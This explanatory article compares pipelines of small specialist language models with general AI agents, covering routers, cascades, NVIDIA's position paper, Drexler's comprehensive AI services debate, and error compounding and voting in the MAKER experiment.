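# Pipelines of small specialist models as substitutes for general AI agents

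## What a pipeline of small specialist models is

A pipeline of small specialist models is an AI system that divides a task among several small language models, each handling one kind of subtask, instead of giving it all to one large model. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and models in use range from under a billion parameters to more than a trillion. Since 2025, several research groups have proposed that small models do most of the work in AI agents, with a planning model or a selection program passing each step to whichever model suits it.

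The proposal matters for cost, because small models are cheap to run, and for who controls capable AI. Small models run on hardware that individuals and small firms already own, while frontier models, the most capable general models available at a given date, mostly run in data centres controlled by the few companies that made them. If a few small models could together do what a frontier model does, those companies' control would matter less.

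### From language model to agent

A language model only returns text. An agent adds tools and a loop. A tool is an ordinary program, such as a web search, a file reader or a Python interpreter, that the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format. The loop is a short piece of code that runs the model, executes any tool call in the output, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the model outputs an answer instead of a tool call. A general agent is a system in which one general-purpose model plans and carries out a whole task this way. This was the usual design in 2025. According to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, a typical agent sent even simple requests to one generalist model on a provider's servers.

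Suppose an office manager attaches twelve PDF invoices and asks a general agent to "find the cheapest supplier in these invoices and draft an order". The model's first input contains the request, the file names and a description of each tool. Its first output is a call to open an invoice. The loop adds the text of that invoice to the input, the model calls for the next one, and after twelve rounds the input holds every invoice and every earlier call. The model then writes a few lines of Python to compare prices with delivery included, receives the result and drafts the order. Because the whole record is still in its input, the model can account for a minimum quantity set in a footnote on the third invoice.

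This completeness means that the model processes the whole growing record again at every turn. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) used per query. A single agent with 8 billion parameters, set to write out its reasoning before acting, used about 19,500. Several agents of that size that divided the work used between 9,100 and 11,700 in total.

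### The same request with a planner and three specialists

In the divided version, a model called the orchestrator takes over the planning. It breaks up the task, assigns the parts to other models, called workers, and combines their results. A worker is a specialist if it handles only one kind of subtask, either because its developers trained it for that subtask or because they gave an ordinary model a narrow prompt and a single set of tools. Żywot and colleagues used the second kind, all from Qwen3, a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One searches the web, one writes and runs code, and one reads files. The workers never communicate with each other. They write their results to a shared memory that only the orchestrator reads. The memory has four headings: the analysis of the query, previous steps, tool results and remaining sub-goals.

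With a drafting specialist in place of the web searcher, the invoice request would run roughly as follows.

| Step | Model | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | The request, the file names, a description of each worker | A plan, and a subtask: list supplier, item, unit price and delivery charge for every invoice |
| 2 | File specialist | That subtask and the twelve PDFs | A table with twelve rows |
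| 3 | Orchestrator | The request, the plan, the table | A subtask: rank the suppliers by cost per unit, delivery included |
| 4 | Code specialist | That subtask and the table | A ranking |
| 5 | Orchestrator | The request, the plan, the table, the ranking | A subtask: write an order to the cheapest supplier |
| 6 | Drafting specialist | Supplier, item, quantity and price | A draft order |
| 7 | Orchestrator | The request and the results so far | The finished order, or a further subtask |

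Each specialist's job is short and repetitive, so a small model could plausibly do it. But the code specialist never receives an invoice, and the drafting specialist receives only four facts. The footnote about the minimum quantity reaches the order only if the orchestrator asked for such conditions in step 1 or the file specialist added a column for them without being asked. A pipeline can therefore fail even when every specialist does its job correctly, because its competence depends on both the specialists' skill and how well the orchestrator writes the subtasks.

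Some pipelines have no orchestrating model. If the office places such an order every Monday, a programmer can fix the sequence of steps in ordinary code and call a language model only within individual steps. The NVIDIA paper calls this "code agency", as opposed to "language model agency", where a model directs the tool calls. Fixed code is cheaper and more predictable, but it can't handle requests the programmer didn't foresee. General agents are attractive mainly because they can take on such requests.

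### What counts as small

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* defines a small language model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough there to serve one user. In 2025, that included most models below 10 billion parameters. Sharma and Mehta's (2025) survey, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, uses size alone, counting models with 1 to 12 billion parameters as small, with exceptions up to about 20 billion. The hardware definition is more useful for questions about access, though the size limit it implies rises as laptops and phones improve.

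The NVIDIA paper defines every model that is not small as large. This puts an open model with 32 billion parameters, which a university group can run on its own server, in the same class as the best commercial model. A finding that small models beat "a large model" can refer to either, with very different consequences.

### Routers and cascades

An orchestrator is the most elaborate way of dividing work among models. A router is simpler and sends each whole request to one model, chosen from a set called the model pool. In Sharma and Mehta's formulation, the pool contains several small models and one large one, and the router picks the model that minimises the expected risk of a bad answer plus the cost in dollars. That risk isn't known in advance, so the router estimates it from signals such as the probability a model assigns to its own output, the agreement among repeated answers to the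 same question, or a register of what each model is good at. Researchers often compare real routers with a hypothetical oracle router, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever the pool contains one. The oracle's accuracy is the highest that any router could achieve with that pool.

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a stronger one runs only if the result looks inadequate. Sharma and Mehta sketch a version in which a small model answers in a prescribed format, and the system accepts the answer if the measured uncertainty is below a threshold and the format is valid. Otherwise, a second small model attempts a repair and the system checks again. After a set number of failures, the request goes to a large model.

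A cascade depends on its check. For the invoices, a program can easily confirm that every row of the table has a number in the price column, but it can't easily confirm that the number is the price per unit rather than per box. A confident misreading therefore passes through to the order.

### Three designs

Proposals for combining small models fall into three designs, which differ in where the frontier model sits, if there is one.

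In an all-small pipeline, every model is small, including the orchestrator. Żywot and colleagues built one with an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator directing workers that had 8 billion or 1.7 billion parameters. The owner of an all-small pipeline can run it without a frontier developer's permission or servers.

A small orchestrator over frontier models differs from a pipeline of small specialists, although the two often have similar names. The orchestrator is a small model that plans and delegates, but its workers include frontier models, which can take the hardest subtasks. ToolOrchestra (Su et al., 2025) follows this design. A high score for such a system is evidence that a small model can delegate well, but it is little evidence about whether small models could do the delegated work. The system also loses the frontier models' abilities if their developer withdraws access.

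In a frontier-led system, a frontier model stays in charge and hands routine subtasks to small models. *Claude Fable and Mythos trim the verbiage* describes a similar feature from the AI search company Perplexity. Frontier models in the cloud start a task, a compact model on the user's Mac handles any step that touches private files, and the system then merges the results. This feature divides the work by privacy, while most proposals would divide it by difficulty, but the frontier models are still in charge.

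Any of these designs can include routers and cascades. A pipeline is not all-small if it contains a cascade that can fall back on a frontier model, even if it rarely does so.

### Three claims

Advocates of small models make three claims that are easy to confuse: combinations of small models cost less than a general agent, are as competent, and widen access to AI.

The claim about cost is the easiest to test, but the result can depend on the unit of measurement. Sharma and Mehta propose measuring cost per successful task, because a cheap call may not save money if it fails and has to be repeated. However, they count a task as successful if the output has the right format and the tool call runs without an error, so even a well-formed order to the wrong supplier would count.

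The NVIDIA paper describes small models as "sufficiently powerful" for the "language modeling errands" of agents, meaning their subtasks, which is a weaker claim than equal competence. Even if a small model can read an invoice as well as a frontier model, a set of small models may not be able to complete a whole purchase, for the reason the footnote illustrates. Testing whether such a set can match a general agent requires comparing the two on complete tasks, with the same tools.

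*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* uses "democratization" to mean that more people and organisations can take part in developing models for agents. This is a different kind of access from capability diffusion, the spread of an ability from the few developers who first have it to many other actors. A small firm that trains an excellent invoice reader has taken part in developing AI without coming any closer to what frontier models can do.

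Evidence for one claim therefore rarely supports the others. A frontier-led system may halve a company's bill without changing who has access to frontier-level ability. A small orchestrator over frontier models may be both cheaper and better than a general agent, but its owner still depends on the frontier developers. Only an all-small pipeline could give frontier-level ability to people without access to a frontier model, and only if the claim of equal competence holds for it.

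### How small models get their skills

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples from one kind of task, adjusting its parameters to that task. For a small model, this takes a few hours of computing on graphics processors, according to the NVIDIA paper. Sharma and Mehta recommend training on 10,000 to 50,000 records of successful agent runs.

Distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, made its R1-Distill models by training smaller models on text generated by R1, its much larger reasoning model. A distilled specialist can run without the large model, but because it learned from that model's output, even a pipeline made only of small models may get part of its ability from a frontier developer's work.

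In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method needs a quick, reliable score. It has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

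### How researchers measure competence

Six benchmarks, or standard test sets, recur in the evidence on small-model systems.

- GAIA asks questions with short factual answers that take several steps to reach, such as searching the web, reading a file and doing a calculation.
- Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, is a collection of very hard questions that specialists wrote across many academic subjects.
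- FRAMES asks questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles.
- Tau-squared-Bench simulates customer service: the agent must help a simulated customer, use the company's tools and keep to its rules, and the customer can take actions too.
- GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level, which experts wrote so that a web search would not easily give the answer away.
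- SWE-Bench Pro gives an agent a real body of code and a change to make, then runs tests on the result.

All six have outcomes that a grader can check against an answer key, a test or a required end state. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives this as one reason why benchmark scores run ahead of usefulness, along with training models towards the tests. A pipeline that matches a general agent on GAIA has matched it at finding checkable answers, but it may not be able to write a usable market report, which frontier models still have trouble doing.

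### What general agents can do in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 general agents could do long stretches of computer work unaided, but much of the result still fell short of a professional standard. OpenAI says its *GPT-6 Astra* can fill in online forms, update customer records and test software, and reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The research institute Epoch AI tested recent models on its own staff's work. In November Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2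 Astra, met the standard the institute expects of an employee. In an earlier round in October, the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Hong and colleagues observed that models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgment. That round covered only eleven tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one attempt. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI in practice, concluded in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the newest model was "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer.

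Much of the research on small-model systems compares them with older models, either GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, or an open model with 32 billion parameters. The evaluation group METR compares models by "time horizon", the length of software task a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to a METR figure that tdo (2025) quoted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. About six months later, Claude Opus 4.6's was around 12 hours, though the test had so few long tasks that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Several stronger models have followed, including Claude Fable 5, which scored 80% on SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026, according to Towards AI's *TAI #209*.

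A pipeline that matches GPT-5 has reached the frontier of summer 2025, while one that matches a 32-billion-parameter model was below the frontier even then. The small models in those experiments date from the same period, though, and newer ones might do better, so the old comparisons are a poor guide to today's gap, which may be wider or narrower.

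## The case made in position papers

The best-known case for small models in agents is *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper that Peter Belcak of NVIDIA and seven colleagues published in June 2025. They argue from existing results and ran no experiments of their own. On NVIDIA's web page for the paper, they call their position a "value statement" about the benefits of even a partial shift from large models to small ones.

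The authors expect small models to take over many of an agent's calls (the times its code runs a language model), while a large model keeps the difficult ones. This is milder than the complete replacement the title suggests, and is closest to a frontier-led system. An agent that makes a hundred calls and sends ninety to small models still needs a large model for the other ten.

### Why small models might be enough

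Belcak and colleagues hold that small models are powerful enough for most of an agent's calls, suit agents better than large models do, and cost less. They support these views with seven arguments.

The argument that small models are powerful enough relies on benchmark scores. Phi-3 small, a Microsoft model with 7 billion parameters, scored about as well on language understanding as models of its generation with up to 70 billion. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o at calling tools. A small model can also use more computation on each answer, for instance by answering several times and choosing the most common result. Benchmark scores are good evidence that a small model can match a larger one at a chosen skill, but they don't carry over to every skill. NVIDIA's *How Small Language Models Are Key to Scalable Agentic AI*, a blog post about the paper, concedes that small models do not beat large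 ones on all benchmarks.

The claim that agents use only a narrow part of a model's abilities is more important to the argument. An agent's developer gives the model detailed instructions, a fixed output format and a short list of tools. A general model can write a sonnet or explain a contract in Portuguese, but the agent's code may need only a supplier's name and a price from it. Belcak and colleagues conclude that a small model fine-tuned for that one job would do just as well. This is persuasive for extracting a price, but less so for calls with a short output and a difficult input. An agent's choice of its next tool may fit on one line, yet the right choice can depend on the whole request and everything the agent has found so far.

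Belcak and colleagues argue that the output needs close control because the same surrounding code has to read it. A missing bracket or misnamed field in a tool call can make that code fail. A small model fine-tuned on a single format should make fewer such mistakes. NVIDIA claims in its blog post that such a model won't drift into another format because it "isn't aware of" any other. That is too strong, since the model's original training included many formats and fine-tuning only makes them less likely to appear. Software can also force any model, large or small, to produce valid output in a given format, which removes much of the fine-tuned model's advantage.

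Three more arguments concern how teams build agents. Small models take little compute to retrain, so a team can add a skill or correct a fault within hours. An agent can easily mix models, because its code can send each call to a different one. Every call also leaves a record of its input and output, which the team can use to train a specialist.

The remaining argument is that small models cost less to run. Belcak and colleagues estimate that serving a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and arithmetic as serving one with 7 billion. That range is close to the ratio of the models' sizes, which is 10 to 25. The blog post gives the same range for a small Llama model compared with one of 405 billion parameters, which is at least 50 times larger, so the figure is best read as a rule of thumb. In a talk that the software company Arize published as *NVIDIA's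 Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak said that the figure assumes the operator keeps the processor fully loaded, and that it changes if the large model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek's R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs roughly a fifth of R1's arithmetic per token, rather than the hundredth that their total sizes would suggest.

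### Converting an agent in six steps

Belcak and colleagues also describe how a team could move a working agent from a large model to small ones.

1. Log every call except those that converse directly with a person. Store the input, the output and any tool calls.
2. Clean the log once it holds enough data. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples suffice for fine-tuning a small model. Remove personal and confidential details, or use software to paraphrase documents so that names and figures are disguised.
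3. Cluster the calls. An algorithm groups similar ones, and each recurring group, such as summarising one type of document, becomes a candidate for a specialist.
4. Select one or more small models for each group, according to their abilities, licence and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune each model on its group's examples. One common method, LoRA, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones. The team can also distil the large model into the small one.
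6. Repeat the process as new logs come in, retraining both the specialists and the router.

The procedure begins with an agent that already works. By the time logging starts, a large model or a programmer has worked out which subtasks the job needs and their order, and the log records that solution. Conversion makes the solution cheaper to run, but it offers no way to find one with small models alone, and there is no specialist for a request unlike anything in the log. In the Arize talk, Belcak similarly advised building a prototype with a strong general model "to map the task", then replacing the most frequent calls.

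NVIDIA has tried something close to this with NVInfo AI, an internal assistant for more than 30,000 employees. A router sends each question to one of seven "experts", which cover subjects such as company policies, public holidays and the cafeteria menu. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team replaced the 70-billion-parameter routing model with an 8-billion-parameter one and also tried smaller ones.

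| Model used as router | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, the original | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no tuning | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt-tuning | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 94% |

Fine-tuning clearly worked, since even a model with a billion parameters learned to sort questions into seven groups almost as well as one seventy times its size. But the reference answers seem to have come mostly from the large model. The team collected 761 examples: 729 original ones, the same number as the answers that users had marked as good, and 32 corrected mistakes. Since 729 out of 761 is 96%, the large model's score may just be the share of its decisions that nobody corrected. The small model would then have learned to copy those decisions, which is enough for a conversion but is poor evidence that a small model could have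 worked out the routing without a large one to learn from.

The team also replaced the model that rewrites each question before the document search, and accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%. To create the training data, Shukla and colleagues found ten bad rewrites in a sample of 250 complaints, picked four, and again used a larger model (405 billion parameters) to generate 5,000 similar examples. They drew the test questions from the same 5,000 examples.

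Employees would have noticed little difference. The two replacements together cut about one second from an average response time of twelve seconds, and routing and rewriting had caused only about 8% of the 495 answers that users marked as bad. The team also had trouble at the start of the procedure because company policy restricted storing complete questions and answers.

### Estimates for three agents

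Belcak and colleagues estimated how many calls small specialists could handle in three open-source agents.

| Agent | What it does | Calls that small models could handle | Harder work, where large models keep an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with roles such as product manager and engineer | 60% | Software architecture, adaptive planning, debugging |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows that use other software | 40% | Reasoning over several steps, following a long conversation |
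| Cradle | Operates ordinary computer programs from screenshots | 70% | Adapting to changes on the screen, recovering from unfamiliar errors |

These percentages are the authors' judgements, based on what each agent uses its language model for and which of those uses looked routine. The authors did not measure how the agents performed with small models in place.

Counting calls also understates the importance of the harder work. If MetaGPT's small models write routine code perfectly but nothing in the system can design the program or find its bugs, the program is unlikely to run. Sharma and Mehta, who want small models to be the default in agents, make a similar distinction between routine and harder work. They would keep large models for complex reasoning that links several facts, safety-critical judgement and combining information from very long texts. A general agent's advantage is likely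 to be greatest in these areas.

The estimates also imply a limit on savings. Suppose every call to a large model costs the same and a small model costs a tenth as much. Moving 60% of the calls then cuts the bill by 54%. Even a free small model would cut it by only 60%, well short of the 90% saved on each call moved. The real saving would probably be smaller, because planning calls tend to contain more text than routine ones.

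### Objections and replies

The objection that Belcak and colleagues discuss at greatest length is that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task. Studies of scaling support this objection by showing that errors fall predictably as developers increase a model's size and training data. Belcak and colleagues also mention research on a "semantic hub", a shared internal representation that a large model uses to relate different languages and kinds of data. Small models may lack the capacity for one.

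Advocates of small models reply that scaling studies compare models with the same architecture (the arrangement of a model's internal parts), whereas small models can use architectures designed for their size. This may narrow the gap, but developers can redesign large models too. Advocates also argue that fine-tuning can make a small model as reliable as a task requires. NVIDIA's router supports this claim, although the comparison was between a fine-tuned small model and a large one without fine-tuning. A small model can also reason for longer because each token costs less, but the extra tokens use up part of the saving. If a model costs a tenth as much per token and needs ten times as many tokens, the saving is gone.

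Their reply to the hub argument is that agents break complex problems into subtasks so simple that general understanding adds little. This assumes the problem has been broken up well. The reply holds when a programmer does this, within the limits of fixed code. But if an orchestrator model does it, that model needs the general understanding that the specialists can do without. NVIDIA's blog post accordingly keeps large models for problems "where subtasks can't be easily decomposed".

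Some evidence suggests that dividing work among small models brings little benefit by itself. Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Scale*, tested open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters alone, as a single agent with tools, and as several agents with a router. The single agent had the best balance between performance and cost. Using several agents added coordination overhead and brought limited gains.

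Another objection is that a large model in a busy data centre may cost less than a small one that often stands idle. A provider with one popular general model can keep its processors busy around the clock, while a company with twelve specialists has to predict demand for each. Suppose again that the small model costs a tenth as much per token when both machines are fully loaded. If its processor is busy 5% of the time and the large model's 50%, the two cost the same per token, because idle hardware still costs money. The company also needs staff to keep the specialists running. Belcak and colleagues accept that this is a valid view and that the answer depends on the case. They point to better scheduling software and falling set-up costs, but write that "the jury is still out". This is hard to reconcile with their abstract, which calls small models "necessarily more economical".

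They also concede that the industry might stay with large models. They consider the barriers to change practical: money already committed to central data centres, benchmarks that reward general ability, and a lack of publicity for small models. They do not say when these barriers might be overcome.

Usage data from one large service have so far gone against the forecast by Belcak and colleagues. *State of AI* (2026) analyses traffic through OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. Among open models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share, while those with 15 to 70 billion gained it. The data leave out models that people run on their own computers, so total use of small models may still have grown. One successful medium model, GPT-OSS 20B, can run on a well-equipped laptop, so it might count as small under Belcak and colleagues' hardware definition.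 Their forecast looks weak for models below 10 billion parameters, but less so for models that fit on a consumer device.

In a letter of July 2025 on NVIDIA's correspondence page, Alexei Novikov, who liked the paper, raised an objection it had not covered. He wrote that more and more people saw reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as a genuine alternative to agentic workflows. Belcak granted that some people argue this, and replied that small models can reason too, within a specialised task. But if one model can plan and carry out a whole job, nobody needs to divide the job in advance, and the general agents of late 2026 do much of their work this way. In favour of small models, Novikov also wrote that many financial institutions cannot send confidential data to an outside provider, so they have a reason to prefer models they can run themselves, even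 if those models are somewhat worse.

### Judges and routers

In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) begin with the market for AI models rather than with the agent. They object to a future in which a few companies sell ever larger general models, and propose "expert orchestration" instead. Both this group and the NVIDIA group have commercial interests. NVIDIA promotes its own Nemotron small models and NeMo conversion software alongside its paper, and six of the ten *Beyond Monoliths* authors are affiliated with Martian, which sells model routing.

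Expert orchestration has two main components, judges and a router. Judges are models or other systems that each score answers for one property, such as factual accuracy, legality or bias. The router uses these scores, along with the user's preferences and each model's price and speed, to decide where to send a request. A user who needs legally sound advice could prioritise legality, and the router would favour models that score well on it. For a complex request, the system could have one model write a plan, another review it, another estimate the cost, and several specialists carry it out.

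The pool can contain thousands of models of any size, including frontier models, which weakens the paper as evidence for small ones. Quirke and colleagues cite a router called CARROT, which scored higher than any single model at a range of costs on a routing benchmark. But if the best general model is in the pool, a good router should at least equal it, and can beat it by sending some questions to other models. To test whether small specialists can replace a frontier model, researchers would have to remove the frontier model from the pool. The benchmark also consists of separate requests, so it does not test whether a system can complete a long task.

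Quirke and colleagues draw on economics, biology and political theory to support the general principle that specialists outperform generalists, but some of the analogies fit language models badly. For example, they cite David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties both gain if each concentrates on what it does relatively best, even if one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him, because it takes time she could spend operating. A company, however, can run a second copy of a general model, so delegating to a small model saves only the cost of running that copy, and Ricardo's argument holds only if the small model is cheaper.

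The papers also cite Condorcet's jury theorem on majority votes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the probability that at least two are right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. If they all fail on the same questions, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and some learn from each other's output, so a panel of them probably falls somewhere in between.

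Quirke and colleagues claim that specialist models would make AI more democratic because a small developer could reach customers by being the best at one thing. They say people currently prefer a single model that does everything because switching between models is a nuisance. A router would remove that nuisance, but it would also give its operator a good deal of power to decide which models receive traffic. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that orchestration could become centralised, and argue that an operator would gain credibility by publishing fair rankings. They also accept that many specialists will be derivatives of large foundation models. Their proposal would spread the income from AI among more developers, but those developers would still be building on the work of a few large companies.

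The position papers argue that a divided system is safer because it is easier to supervise. Each handover between models is a place to inspect the work, no single model controls the whole task, and the operator can replace a model that proves untrustworthy. These are advantages if the judges are good. But Quirke and colleagues also suggest that expert orchestration could reach artificial general intelligence sooner than general models would. Policy researchers now discuss this possibility under the name "patchwork AGI". If AGI arrived sooner, there would be less time to develop the safeguards that Quirke and colleagues hope for.

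### Drexler's services and the main reply

The idea that many limited systems could replace one general agent is older than today's language models. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) opposed the common assumption that very advanced AI would be a single self-improving agent, and proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative. Shah (2019), in a summary with the same title, defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

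Drexler argues that no single service needs every ability. People will always want new services, so they need a general capacity to create them. Creating a service is also a task, and AI systems can learn to do it by training a new system or combining existing ones. A collection of services that can produce any further service on demand is as general as a general agent, so Drexler sees no compelling practical reason to build the agent. He adds that engineers could test each component of the collection separately, compare rival versions and use one system to look for faults in another.

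Drexler writes that the "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" is effectively equivalent to the "general" in artificial general intelligence, so by definition an agent could not offer anything beyond what a complete set of services offers. This definition doesn't settle how well the services would work together or how much they would cost. Drexler's services also don't have to be small. He points out that extensive knowledge of the world can improve a translation, even though translation is a bounded task. This weakens the claim that an agent's calls need only a small model because each call is narrow.

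The main reply came from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo argued that many complex tasks do not divide easily into subtasks, and used the writing of his own essay as an example. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on a wide range of background knowledge and which he revised as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold that impression and pass it to another that did the writing. Ngo accepted that an AI system could have distinct parts, but he objected to requiring people to specify, or at least understand, what each part does and how the parts communicate, because he expected systems that learn their own internal organisation to perform better.

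Ngo added that people use largely the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, building those faculties once, in one system, may be more efficient. Shah reached a similar conclusion from the history of machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained on a whole task had outperformed systems that engineers assembled from separately designed stages. Shah expected services to arrive first because they need less computation, but expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

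Large language models have since strengthened this reply. A single model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and a developer can often turn it into a specialist with only a prompt. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that this significantly weakened, but did not refute, his argument that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable, and noted that developers continued to adapt general models to particular tasks to make them cheaper and more reliable.

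Ngo also anticipated the main difficulty for pipelines of small models. He argued that weaker services are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent, because whatever combines them for a new task needs a broad understanding of the world. A pipeline's orchestrator therefore needs this understanding even if its specialists, such as a model that reads invoices, do not. Belcak and colleagues avoid the difficulty by leaving the hardest decisions to a large model, which isn't possible in a pipeline made only of small models.

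## Formal analysis of splitting a task among weaker models

Drexler and Ngo disagreed about whether many limited systems could match one general system. Probability theory and information theory show how accurate each model and how independent the models' errors must be before several weak models can succeed where one would fail. They can't settle the disagreement for any particular set of models.

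### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole task then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 10-step task succeeds about 90% of the time, a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about 0.004% of the time, or about once in 23,000 attempts.

Small differences in accuracy therefore matter a great deal in long tasks. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 98% accuracy, the task can have only 34 steps for the same chance, and at 99.9% it can have 693. A small model that trails a frontier model by one percentage point may manage tasks only half as long, even though the gap looks negligible on a benchmark of single questions.

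The same arithmetic applies to general agents, since an agent that makes 100 tool calls also has 100 chances to go wrong. A pipeline can also lose information at each handover. For both, the formula overestimates the chance of failure if the system can catch its own mistakes. A programming agent can repair code that fails a test and carry on, so only undetected errors lower its chance of success.

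### Correcting errors by voting

A system can also run a model several times on the same step and treat the answers as votes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) draw votes until one answer leads every other by k. With only two candidate answers, the right one wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), where p is the probability that a single vote is right.

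The formula is easier to follow as odds. With k = 3, the winner always finishes three votes ahead, as in 3–0, 4–1 or 5–2. Swapping every vote in a sequence that the right answer wins produces one that the wrong answer wins. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second, because it has three more right votes than wrong ones. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins the vote. At p = 0.99, a single answer has odds of 99 to 1 of being right, and a vote with a lead of three has odds of 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. A chain of 1,000 steps then succeeds about 99.9% of the time instead of 0.004%. Most votes end 3–0, so voting takes only about three times as many model calls as a single run.

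Voting requires more model calls as accuracy falls. The table shows the formula's results for a 1,000-step task that must succeed at least 99% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Lead needed | Average runs per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 8 |
| 80% | 9 | 15 |
| 70% | 14 | 35 |
| 60% | 29 | 145 |
| 51% | 288 | 14,400 |

Suppose a frontier model is right 99% of the time and a small model costs a tenth as much per run. The frontier model needs three runs per step, which cost as much as 30 runs of the small one. The small model is cheaper overall if it is right 80% of the time, but not if it is right 70% of the time. Below 50%, voting between the right answer and a single wrong one lowers accuracy. If a model is right 40% of the time, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of three only 23% of the time. This two-way race is the worst case, because when the wrong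 answers differ, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is the most common.

Like Condorcet's jury theorem, these figures hold only if the errors are independent.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier study by Apple, reasoning models that tried to write out the whole solution failed completely beyond about eight disks, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the new work.

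The new system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a two-line strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which goes into the next call. MAKER discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, because both are signs of confused reasoning. It accepts an answer once that answer leads by three votes.

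The model was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. In trials it got 0.22% of moves wrong, so without voting it would have made a mistake about every 450 moves. With voting, its chance of a perfect run was about 99% by the formula, and the run was perfect. Before choosing it, Meyerson and colleagues estimated what several models would cost for a 95% chance of success.

| Model | Moves wrong | Lead needed | Projected cost |
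|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Kimi-K2 | 3.9% | 6 | $22,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none suffices | – |

The comparison supports the economic case for cheaper models. The open model gpt-oss-20B made 16 times as many errors as gpt-4.1-mini and would still have cost half as much. The team chose gpt-4.1-mini only because its service was more reliable. But Llama 3.2 3B, the only model in the table known to have under 10 billion parameters, got every sampled move wrong, and voting can't correct that. OpenAI has not published the size of gpt-4.1-mini, so the successful run doesn't show that a model small enough to run on a laptop could do the same.

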